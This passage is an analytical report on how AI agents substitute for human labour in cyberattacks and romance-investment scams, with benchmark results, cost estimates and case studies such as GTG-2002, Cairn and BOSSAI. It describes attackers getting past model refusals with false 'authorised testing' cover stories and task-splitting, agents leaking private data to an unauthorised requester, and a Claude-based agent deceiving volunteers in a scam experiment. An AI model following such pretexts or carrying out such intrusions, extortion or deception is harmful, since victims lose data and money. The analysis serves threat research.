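OpenAI's internal figures support the critics. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that between March and October 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data like these that agents' horizons are far shorter on real work than on METR's tests, and that the gap is growing.

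OpenAI's research may be a poor guide to crime, though, because a researcher there knows a great deal about the project, while some of Conti's recruits didn't even know who employed them. METR compares its agents with a new employee or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project, which may be a better comparison for the routine part of a gang's work. It is less suitable for choosing victims or deciding how hard to press them for money.

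A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closer to an actual attack. It uses a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking all of it over, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI reported that in May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had also managed 3 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. To finish 60% of the time, an agent must get each step right about 98.4% of the time, including by retrying, if the steps are equally hard and independent. Ten attempts is a small sample, so the newer version's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25%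 to nearly 90%.

The network was also an easy target. AISI acknowledges that the models started with access to it, that it had no defenders or defensive software, and that there was no penalty for setting off alerts. The institute's later test on a network with serious defences partly addresses this objection, although nobody was defending that network either.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular, which tests AI models for hacking ability, did this work with OpenAI.

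### What set high-risk accounts apart

Laboratory tests provide little evidence of how attackers use agents in practice. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compares the accounts' activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and identifies 13,873 instances of 482 techniques.

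They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: how threatening the user appeared, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. With addition, someone who has built working malware still gets a substantial score even if no victim is known. The score therefore measures how worrying an account was and doesn't predict whether its attacks would succeed.

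The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second half. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase.

Technical skill was a weak guide to risk. When the researchers removed skill from the risk score, the correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a user employed was no more informative, with a correlation of 0.27. Four-fifths of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but they were no riskier than those that had used only the chat interface.

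What users asked the model to do mattered more. Most used it for preparation, and 69% had it develop tools such as malware. Only 54 accounts used it to move between machines inside a network they had already broken into. Those accounts scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

The highest score, 100, went to an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disrupted in November 2025. The attackers used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The attackers differed in their scaffold, which let Claude run the hacking tools, read the results and choose the next move through many stages of the attack. Guru and colleagues conclude that the line between low-risk and high-risk actors is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning how an attacker connects agents and tools into a continuous operation.

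The evidence is stronger for the first half of that conclusion than for the second. MITRE's catalogue has no entry for orchestration, and Guru and colleagues report no measure of it across the 832 accounts, relying heavily instead on the one espionage campaign. The argument is also somewhat circular, because the score includes the model's contribution, so an attacker who hands more of the work to the model will tend to score higher. Building a good scaffold may itself take skill.

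The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in enough detail. If the most skilled attackers avoid detection or use open-weight models that Anthropic can't monitor, the study leaves out the people who might show a strong link between skill and risk. The scores also don't show how many people were behind each account.

### What coordination costs with agents

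An operator who uses agents avoids many of Conti's expenses. The operator doesn't have to interview agents, organize them into shifts, pay them a share of the ransom or worry about keeping them loyal.

Instead of wages, the operator pays for tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies bill customers. The faster OpenAI model needed $168 worth to take over AISI's defended network, about two days' pay at Conti's average of $1,806 a month. But costs grow quickly when someone keeps many agents working. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of tokens a day in October 2026, more than Conti's average employee earned in a month, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth a day.

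Spending more on a model doesn't always produce better results. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made dozens of improvements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, human work was better value than even the best model above roughly $3,300. A criminal using stolen access to a model can ignore such comparisons while the access lasts.

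Someone also has to check whether the agents did what they claim. An operator who spends *c* minutes checking each hour of an agent's work can keep up with 60/*c* agents. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A person running 16 agents has less than four minutes an hour to check each one.

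Criminals can sometimes skip checking the agents' work. A fraudster loses little when an agent sends a clumsy letter to the wrong person, whereas a bank might lose a customer. But an extortion attempt could fail if the agents falsely report that they have copied a company's files.

Broken runs also waste time and money. Shapira and colleagues told two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they kept replying for about an hour, using computing power with no defined end point. A person has to notice such a loop, or a scheduled job that never started, and fix it. Vague instructions can do more damage, because an agent that misreads them may delete the wrong files before anyone can intervene.

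An operator can't trust agents completely, even though they have no motive for betrayal. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher with no authority over an agent claimed to be short of time and got a list of 124 emails from it, most of them unrelated to him. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number, then forwarded the entire email containing it. A criminal's agents could reveal their operator's plans the same way if they read messages from victims or strangers.

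## Cyberattacks run by one person with AI agents

Between August 2025 and November 2026, AI developers and security companies described computer break-ins in which AI agents did most of the hacking. Some of these campaigns had a single operator, and a group ran at least one. For several others, nobody has established how many people were involved.

### Two campaigns that Anthropic stopped in 2025

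An extortionist whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 used Claude Code to target at least 17 organisations in about a month in the summer of 2025. The extortionist gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that included preferred methods, rules for choosing targets and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, collected passwords, wrote malware and stole files. The victims included a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution, according to Anthropic.

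Claude also did work that required some judgement. It read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes asking for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. It drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing an organisation with selling its data or blackmailing the people named in that data. Jacob Klein of Anthropic said in the interview excerpted by OODA Loop that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end".

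The extortionist still had to write the instructions, direct the sessions and presumably handle any money. In its report, Anthropic doesn't mention any victim who paid or estimate what the operation cost. The number of victims is also tentative, since Anthropic writes that the operation was "potentially affecting" the 17 organisations. The company saw the activity on its own service, banned the accounts and began building a detector for similar behaviour.

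GTG-1002, another case reported by Anthropic, involved more than one person. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and believes that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. Its account refers throughout to human "operators", in the plural. The group targeted about 30 technology and chemical companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a few of them.

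Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign in which Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, a figure also reported in Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* (2025). The operators built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as checking whether a password worked, and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms. They kept three decisions for themselves: when to go from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to get further in, and which data to take.

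If people do 10% to 20% of the work on each target, the same staff can cover five to ten times as many targets. GTG-1002 is therefore evidence that a team needed less labour for each target, but not that one person could have replaced the team.

The saving may also be smaller than fivefold. Anthropic based its estimate on the operation's pace, number of requests and pattern of activity. An agent that sends fifty useless requests where a person would have sent one good one increases its share of the activity without saving anyone's time. The estimate also covers only tactical work, so it leaves out the weeks or months somebody may have spent building the framework.

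### Agents in criminals' daily work

By the spring of 2026, ordinary criminals were using agents too. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) describes a server that an attacker had left open to the internet, with more than 13,000 files on it. The attacker worked with Claude Code and OpenClaw every day, much as a programmer does, to fix problems and refine a system for breaking into many victims at once. The system checked which stolen passwords worked and ranked the victims by value.

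A campaign from the second quarter of 2026 needed much less human attention. The attacker, who probably wanted money, took over an organisation's cloud account, then used a coding chatbot to plan and build a set of agents and run them from that account. In less than six hours, the agents collected thousands of other organisations' passwords and keys. They ran the search for weaknesses and fixed their own errors. Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, investigated the break-in, and Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) summarises the findings. Google doesn't say whether the attacker was one person.

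In the clearest case of a lone attacker, someone copied Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex onto a hacked server. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's whole working folder and gave it to researchers at OALABS. They recovered more than 1,000 sessions, including the attacker's prompts and the models' reasoning, and found that the attacker had broken into at least 14 companies, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*.

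This attacker did little of the work himself. He preferred Claude to Codex and gave it vague orders such as "recon this". Claude found exposed services, wrote code to exploit them, and took data and passwords. After each successful break-in, it wrote a report estimating the dollar value of what it had taken. The attacker also asked Claude to improve his CV, which contained his full name and education, and he later revealed his home internet address. The researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa. They found no proof that he made any money.

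One inexperienced person evidently ran these 14 break-ins, but the agents seem mainly to have given him skills he lacked. A skilled attacker might have broken into the same companies alone, though more slowly.

In July 2026, an attacker spent about four days inside the Taiwanese government's networks. The attacker mapped 21 connected systems, cracked 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI assisted cyberattack on government systems*. The Israeli security company Dream attributed the work to a system of several AI agents. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack and said its monitoring units had first spotted the unusual activity in July, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). Many people suspected China, but Taiwan didn't confirm which country was responsible,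 and a large team may have been behind the agents.

### The Cairn campaign in numbers

The Cairn campaign, which Snorre Fagerland watched, is the best measured of these cases. The attacker started on 25 September 2026 with online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Within about three weeks, the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and had broken into sites belonging to more than 100 companies. Reuters identified the farm-equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins among them. Successful break-ins typically took around 23 hours. The agents appeared to run on a mixture of Claude Code and China's DeepSeek, and Fagerland estimated that they had used roughly $5,000 worth of tokens.

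The agents' persistence impressed Fagerland, who had assumed that such agents needed at least some supervision. At one big company they found no weakness in the main application, so they searched public records for related systems, found a control panel and worked on it for hours until they got in.

About 100 of the 1,200 attempts succeeded, a rate of 8% (or 9% by Fagerland's own count of just over 1,100 attempts). The tokens cost about $50 per successful break-in, or $4 per attempt.

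Reuters gives a duration only for the successful attempts. If every attempt took 23 hours, the agents worked for 1,200 × 23 = 27,600 hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 14 years to work that many hours. Fitting them into three weeks would take 230 people working 40 hours a week.

The agents may well have given up sooner on the sites they couldn't break into. The next table keeps 23 hours for the 100 successes and varies the average time for the 1,100 failures.

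| Average length of a failed attempt | Total agent hours | Person-years | Attempts running at any moment | Token cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 hours | 27,600 | 13.8 | 55 | $0.18 |
| 5 hours | 7,800 | 3.9 | 15 | $0.64 |
| 1 hour | 3,400 | 1.7 | 7 | $1.47 |

The costs in the last column are suspiciously low. In AISI's test on a defended network, the faster OpenAI model used $168 worth of tokens in 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour. At that rate, $5,000 would buy about 460 hours, a fifth of the time the 100 successes alone took. Cheaper models probably explain part of the difference. Agents also spend a lot of time waiting for websites and scanning programs to respond, which uses no tokens. The 23 hours are therefore elapsed time, and a skilled person might have needed fewer hours of actual work.

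So the agents probably replaced less than 14 person-years of labour. But even the bottom row amounts to well over a year of full-time work, done in three weeks for someone who wrote fewer than 100 characters of instructions.

Some attackers avoid even the $50 by stealing access to models and computing power. Google considers the cost of good models and computing power one of the main barriers for criminals who want to use AI. The man in the OALABS case had a collection of other people's Claude installations. In November 2026, Amazon's researchers used decoy servers to record agents searching for keys to AI services. The Hacker News' *AI Agents* reports that, according to the agents' own records, the models searching for keys were themselves run on stolen keys.

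### BOSSAI and exploit_agent

One operator, whom the security company Acronis describes as Taiwanese, used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis published its investigation of the system, called BOSSAI, on 4 November 2026. Some agents wrote code, some scanned websites and others carried out attacks. The agents took medical and emergency-dispatch records in Taipei and about 206,800 home telephone records in Mexico. In Thailand they listed 489 targets at 45 universities and got data from three of the universities, according to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*.

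This operator had a lot to do, because the 12 agents didn't communicate with each other and the operator had to fit their work together. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* describes how the operator used the messaging apps WeChat and LINE to assign jobs, watch progress and run several operations at once. Several tools ran without needing approval, and reusable instructions carried methods and target details from one campaign to the next. The agents made many mistakes, partly because the operator had to use weaker open-weight models after commercial ones refused to attack.

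BOSSAI's operator did the job of a middle manager at Conti, but managed software instead of people. Acronis concludes that one person can now run a campaign that used to need a full team, which is plausible given the variety of targets across 11 countries. But the operator also built the whole system, which Acronis's researchers compare to what many professionals are trying to build at work. Few of the people who might want to carry out attacks on this scale could build such a system.

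Two weeks later, Google announced that it had found attackers automating an attack with no person involved at any stage "for the first time". Its evidence was a system called exploit_agent. When a company publishes a patch (a correction to its software), the changed code can reveal where the flaw was. Exploit_agent compares the old and new versions of popular web applications to look for the flaw, then writes an exploit and runs it against sites that may not have installed the patch (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). It uses several agents and both commercial and locally run models.

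Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server together with stolen data. The code had comments in Russian, and the data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto (2026) writes of "hackers" in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, but comments in Russian don't show how many people were involved.

The evidence that the system worked is also thin. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google hasn't published the number of victims or shown that any exploit written by exploit_agent produced the stolen data. A note in the configuration file described the system as a "pilot". Writing an exploit that works is also much harder than writing one that doesn't. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of the 21 October 2026 patch for two flaws in the programming language PHP,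 and most did nothing. Google thinks AI wrote many of them.

### The cases side by side

| Case | People | Organisations or sites tried | Broken into | Work left to people | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002 | One, according to Anthropic | Not published | At least 17, "potentially" | Writing instructions, directing sessions | Anthropic saw it on its own service |
| GTG-1002 | Several | About 30 | A few | Building the framework, approving each stage, choosing data | Anthropic saw it on its own service |
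| OALABS case | One | Not published | At least 14 | Short, vague prompts | The owner of a hijacked server copied the attacker's files |
| Cairn | Probably one | More than 1,200 | More than 100 | Fewer than 100 characters of instructions | The attacker left control panels exposed |
| BOSSAI | One, according to Acronis | Hundreds | Several, number not published | Building the system, assigning jobs, combining results | The operator misconfigured a server |
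| exploit_agent | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Setting up the system | The attacker left a server exposed |

Cairn is the only one of the six with a published estimate of cost.

### How investigators count people

Investigators usually have to infer how many people carried out an attack. An attacker's server may contain accounts, commands and chat histories, but people can share an account or use several. Writers therefore don't always agree on the number. Constantinescu (2025), in *Cybercriminals Exploit Anthropic's AI in Global Extortion Campaign*, attributes the GTG-2002 attacks to a "cybercrime gang", although Anthropic describes a single operator in the report he is covering.

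The OALABS case has the best evidence, because the researchers could read everything the attacker typed on that server and he had uploaded his own CV. But the logs cover only his conversations with agents, so if someone else sold the stolen data, that person would probably not appear in them. In most of these cases, "one operator" means that one person seems to have directed the agents, and the evidence doesn't show whether anyone else helped with the money.

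It is also unclear whether such attacks would have needed a team in 2020. TrendAI, the business-security arm of Trend Micro, examined servers that three attackers used against Japan in 2026. The first attacker used a program called CyberStrikeAI to divide nearly all the work among 44 agents. The second led the attack personally and used a language model to speed up planning and write tools. The third used AI only to write tools and scripts, yet ran at least six campaigns between January and October. Some of this attacker's lists included targets in Britain, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia (The Hacker News, *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*, 2026).

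TrendAI describes this third attacker as an experienced operator who routinely automates tasks. If that was one person, then someone with enough skill could already run campaigns across several countries with conventional software and a little help from AI. The first attacker's 44 agents would then have saved time, but not replaced colleagues the attacker would otherwise have needed. TrendAI writes that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", but that AI has enlarged the attackers' workforce.

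### Careless attackers and interested witnesses

BOSSAI, exploit_agent, the Bissa scanner, the Cairn campaign and all three of TrendAI's cases were discovered through exposed servers. This could inflate the count of lone operators, because they have no colleague to check their settings.

Nobody knows the real percentages, but suppose that lone operators run one in five campaigns, and that 10% of them expose a server, compared with 2% of teams. Out of 1,000 campaigns, researchers would then find 20 run by one person and 16 run by teams. Lone operators would account for more than half of the discovered campaigns despite running only a fifth of the total.

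Other ways of discovering attacks have different biases. Anthropic sees only its own users. Amazon's decoys catch agents that attack indiscriminately, and incident responders such as Mandiant see only victims who noticed the attack and could afford to call them. Taiwan's government spotted the unusual activity with its own monitoring units, which a small online shop is unlikely to have. Investigators using each of these methods have found attacks in which agents did much of the work, so this finding is somewhat less likely to result from the bias of any one method.

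Most of the companies that report these attacks also sell protection against them. Acronis (2026) presented BOSSAI in a press release in which it calls its own product an "AI-native" platform. Google sells security services through Mandiant. Anthropic has mixed incentives, because a report that criminals use Claude is embarrassing but also advertises how capable Claude is. All of these companies choose which cases to publish, and they have less reason to publicize cases in which the agents achieved nothing.

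Companies with a commercial interest in cyberattacks don't always publish alarming reports, however. Rapid7, which also sells security products, published one of the most sceptical reports of 2026. Some of the central facts are also supported by sources that don't sell security products. Reuters examined the Cairn data and questioned the victims, and Taiwan's ministry confirmed the intrusion there.

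### What a breach amounts to

The victims' replies to Reuters show that the word "breach" can cover a wide range of incidents. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja said the attacker had got into a separate site containing only product-support material. Cummins said it was investigating a report about a site run by an outside supplier. Reuters couldn't establish how much data, if any, the attacker had taken from the 100 companies.

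By TrendAI's count, CyberStrikeAI's agents produced a report on each of at least 19 organisations, but their work on those organisations was "validation activity", which means testing whether a weakness was real. Adding these 19 to the Cairn hundred would mix tests with break-ins.

Counts of breaches are an even poorer measure of income. A ransom demand doesn't show that the victim paid, and the dollar values in the OALABS attacker's reports were Claude's guesses. Making money from stolen data takes further steps, such as finding a buyer or persuading a victim to pay, and these cases provide little evidence that agents can complete those steps.

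Some campaigns took things of obvious value. Another Cairn user whom Fagerland observed stole a large quantity of credit-card data, and a third tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. The Israeli firm Gambit Security documented a spree in September 2026 in which agents helped to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 card records. Gangs have access to the same agents as people working alone. A month earlier, Gambit had found Russian-speaking extortionists using the coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations.

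### Whether criminals have adopted full autonomy

Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026) reported that fully autonomous hacking systems were possible but that attackers were "not embracing them as expected". Criminals mainly used AI for routine jobs such as drafting phishing messages, translating, correcting code and sorting stolen data. The market for criminal AI was unstable and full of hype. Many products were repackaged public models, and some were scams that targeted their buyers.

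Check Point Research concludes that attacks directed by AI have moved from state-sponsored experiments to criminal use, with several operations relying on Claude Code for weeks at a time.

Part of this disagreement comes from looking at different attackers. Rapid7 studied what sellers offer to criminals. An attacker who downloads Cairn for free and connects it to a stolen Claude account would not need to visit that market, and neither would the operator of BOSSAI, who built a system from open-source parts. Rapid7 could be right about the customers of criminal AI services and still have missed the most advanced attackers.

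The situation also changed during the year. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Sandra Joyce of Google said in April that mass-scale attacks run by agents had not yet been widely observed. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* quotes her colleague John Hultquist, who by September thought it safe to assume that all attackers used AI "in some capacity", though Google had still "not yet observed" fully autonomous attacks. Google announced exploit_agent in November. On 13 November the FBI, which does not sell security products, warned that attackers had been using a program called ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and energy. Like Cairn, ARTEX is a free tool that security testers can use legitimately.

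As of late 2026, the FBI's warning and Google's findings are strong evidence that some criminals are at least trying autonomous agents, but they don't show what share of criminals use them. A few dozen serious cases can be enough for an agency to issue a warning, and Google's analysts still describe some of the groups as experimenting.

Sources also use "fully autonomous" to mean different things. Klein said in 2025 that Claude had executed an extortion campaign end to end. SecureWorld called the Taiwan case of July 2026 the first fully autonomous attack on a government, though many of the security professionals SC Media consulted wouldn't go that far. Google then claimed a first in November, and its claim is the narrowest of the three because it covers only the path from a published patch to an attempted break-in. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology,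 was more careful still, saying in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* that the system was "set up" to go from the patch to the attempt without a person steering each step.

The number of people an attack needs depends only partly on how autonomous its AI agents are. BOSSAI's operator intervened constantly but, according to Acronis, had no accomplices, while GTG-1002 left most of the work to Claude and still involved several people. Autonomy increases the number of targets one person has time to handle. Rapid7 has doubts about autonomy but agrees that AI lets more people do tasks that used to require outside support.

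Attackers who leave agents unsupervised are easier to catch. Google's analysts observed that the current programs "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces. That hardly matters to someone who attacks 1,200 online shops and needs to succeed against only 100, but a spy who wants to stay inside one ministry's network for two years can't accept the risk. Costello thinks well-funded state teams still have the advantage in such long operations. Google expects the programs to become harder to detect as the models improve.

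## Fraud with AI agents in place of scam workers

A romance-investment scam is mostly conversation. The fraudster befriends or courts a stranger online, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. ICIJ (2026), a consortium of investigative journalists, cites US Federal Trade Commission figures for all romance scams in 2025: over 70,000 reports and record losses of about $1.47 billion. That is roughly $21,000 per report, though people who lose a lot may be more likely to report it.

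### Who does what in a scam compound

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of the division of labour in these scams. It draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, smugglers and money launderers.

Workers start by messaging strangers in bulk to find out who has money and who is lonely, and they drop everyone else. For weeks or months, they write to the remaining targets every day under an invented identity, following a script. Once a target trusts the invented person, the worker hands the target over to a senior specialist, who steers them to a fake trading site, shows them false profits and presses them to invest more. Launderers then move the money, often through other people's bank accounts.

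In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled first contact and daily conversation with targets. The other 13% made the investment pitch, managed the operation, laundered the money and ran the technology. Some of the technology was cheap. One trafficked worker had heard that a copy of a trading site cost a little over $200.

*A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in scam operations. A single compound can hold tens of thousands. Recruiters deceived most of these people about the work or the conditions, and managers sometimes sell them to other compounds. The 300,000 also includes people who chose the job.

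The estimate also doesn't show whether the workforce is growing, because the same office's earlier estimate covered only people whom gangs may have forced to run scams in two countries. UNOG Newsroom's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia* gives that earlier estimate as at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia.

### One worker, 50,000 targets

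Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, from southern India, was one of the captives. Traffickers took him to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) includes his account, which comes from a June 2026 investigation by the Associated Press (AP) and the American documentary series FRONTLINE. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once, using software built on American AI models. Records he smuggled out indicate that he targeted some 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month.

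Fifty thousand people a month is nearly 1,700 a day. Even in a 16-hour shift, that is about 35 seconds per person, so most of them can't have received much more than an opening message. The hundred simultaneous chats are a better measure of his workload. Gressel and colleagues describe workers managing "dozens" of conversations at once, which suggests that the software may have raised output per worker severalfold. Nobody seems to have measured the same workers' output before and after they started using it.

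The AP worked with C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, to find out what such software does. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026) describes a translation program covering more than 100 languages, with a chatbot that suggests replies suited to the scammer's fake profession. Another program put 15 messaging platforms on one screen, drafted automatic replies and kept track of targets so that one scammer could pass them to the next. A third took random screenshots of workers' computers and reported on their behaviour to their bosses.

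Much of this evidence comes from the programs' code and advertising, which show what the software could do but not how well it worked. At the AP's request, the company TRM Labs traced cryptocurrency payments and found that scammers who had bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars. This is some indication that the tools were useful, although the scammers may also have taken in a lot before they bought them.

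All this software is designed for a person at a desk. Koorimannil's supervisors walked between the rows with electric batons, but compounds don't need batons or screenshot programs to control AI agents. Translation software has also widened the pool of potential trafficking victims because, as C4ADS points out, compounds can now recruit workers regardless of the languages they speak.

A scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write to its targets was still recruiting workers. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the network's members made advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas. They also used ChatGPT to record workers' debts and fines, and some of their conversations referred to escape attempts.

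### A week of conversation with an AI agent

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an agent could do the conversation stage by itself. They recruited volunteers, mainly from a university community, for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers didn't know that one partner was an AI agent. Twenty-two of the 32 people who enrolled finished the study.

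The agent ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its scaffold saved a summary of each day's chat, delayed replies so they seemed human, and determined when to restart a conversation that had gone quiet. The human partners had six hours of training and then followed the same seven-day plan, which was based on real scammers' playbooks.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. When the AI agent asked, 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) installed it, compared with 18% (about four) when a human partner asked. The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. When the agent forgot one person's name or introduced itself twice, the volunteers accepted a simple excuse.

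The trust result is the firmer of the two. Gressel and colleagues call the difference in compliance significant but give no p-value for it in the body of the paper. Every volunteer received both requests, so only those who agreed to just one of them count in a test of the difference. Under a standard sign test, the chance of such an uneven result by luck is about 3% if all four people who agreed to the human partner's request also agreed to the AI's, and about 18% if none of them did.

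The two requests also differed, in that the human partners recommended a puzzle app while the agent recommended a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful.

Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking, so the experiment can't show how many strangers would have ignored the agent's first message. It lasted a week, while real scams can last for months.

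The human partners, who hadn't practised for months and weren't being threatened, were probably weaker than real scammers, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge. All 34 compound insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards also said that they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, polish and draft replies. The experiment didn't test whether an agent does better than a practised worker who already has ChatGPT, which is the practical question for a compound's boss. However, a worker with a hundred chats open can give each victim only a little attention, and an agent doesn't have that problem.

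### Staffing with and without chat workers

The Myanmar division shows how much labour is at stake. Of its 300 people, about 261 did the chatting and 39 did everything else. Suppose that agents take over the chats, and that one person can check the agents doing the work of *k* former chat workers. The same amount of fraud then needs

39 + 261/*k* people.

The formula gives about 170 people when *k* is 2 and 65 when *k* is 10. The number can't drop below 39, however good the agents become at chatting, because the formula assumes that people still do the rest of the work.

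The organiser can use the saving to run the same fraud with fewer people, or to keep 300 people and cheat more victims. The table uses *k* = 10 and assumes that the work of the 39 grows in proportion to the fraud.

| | Before | Same fraud, fewer people | More fraud, same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting, or checking the agents that chat | 261 | 26 | 120 |
| Pitch, management, laundering, technology | 39 | 39 | 180 |
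| Total staff | 300 | 65 | 300 |
| Amount of fraud | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |

The last column would be hard to reach because about 141 people who used to follow a script would have to become closers, launderers or technicians. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that syndicates trust only their most skilled people with the pitch, because a mistake there wastes weeks of preparation. If an organiser can't find more people with that skill, extra conversations only leave more victims waiting for a specialist. The agents might still increase the takings by picking richer victims or making them more trusting.

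In the middle column, removing 261 people reduces the organiser's need for trust less than it seems to, because many of them are captives whose loyalty the organiser never needed. The 39 who remain include the people who handle the money and know how the business works, so they are the accomplices in the ordinary sense.

Captives also endanger an organiser because some of them get out and talk. The AP's investigation used tens of thousands of leaked files and interviews with three dozen current and former scammers, according to DVB's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026). A division that replaced its chat workers with AI agents would have far fewer people able to smuggle out its records.

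### Which outcome the evidence favours

So far, the evidence suggests that scam operations are using AI to commit more fraud with the same number of workers, or more. Koorimannil had AI software that helped him chat with more than 100 people at once, and his bosses still kept him working. The Cambodian network was hiring. Satellite images show at least 25 new compounds built deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown along the Thai border in autumn 2025. OHCHR also reports that after raids, compounds quickly replace freed workers with new recruits.

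Some of those 25 compounds may have replaced others that the crackdown closed, so they aren't proof of growth. But they make it likely that the organisers still needed buildings full of workers.

This evidence is biased, however, toward fraud run from compounds. It comes from satellite images of buildings and from survivors of places that held people, and a fraud that agents ran from a rented server would involve no such buildings or survivors. Investigators who look for compounds will keep finding them even if part of the business has moved elsewhere. OpenAI's evidence is less affected because the company can see how people use its models wherever they are, although it began investigating the Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp.

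Gressel and colleagues had heard of syndicates automating first contact, but of none that had fully automated the conversation stage or a whole scam. Small trials were under way, such as having one worker use a model to answer several victims at once. The researchers think cheaper models and more police raids will eventually make full automation inevitable. Their prediction is based on incentives and depends on how much captive workers cost.

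### Whether captives are too cheap to replace

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model by the message. This is plausible. If a worker sends 2,000 messages in a shift and an agent's message costs one cent, agents would do the same work for $20, which could well be more than a compound spends per shift to feed, house and guard one captive. At a tenth of a cent per message, the cost would be $2. The insiders' claim dates from late 2024 and 2025, so a fall in model prices since then could have made agents cheaper than trafficked workers.

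Hansen (2026), in *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia's scam centers*, describes work in the compounds as "a system of paid but forced labor". Compounds take back some of the pay by charging inflated prices for basic amenities, and one insider had received a bill for "breathing seaside air". They can also make money from captives through debts, fines and selling them to other compounds, even before the captives cheat anyone. An organiser who replaced these workers with AI agents would give up that income.

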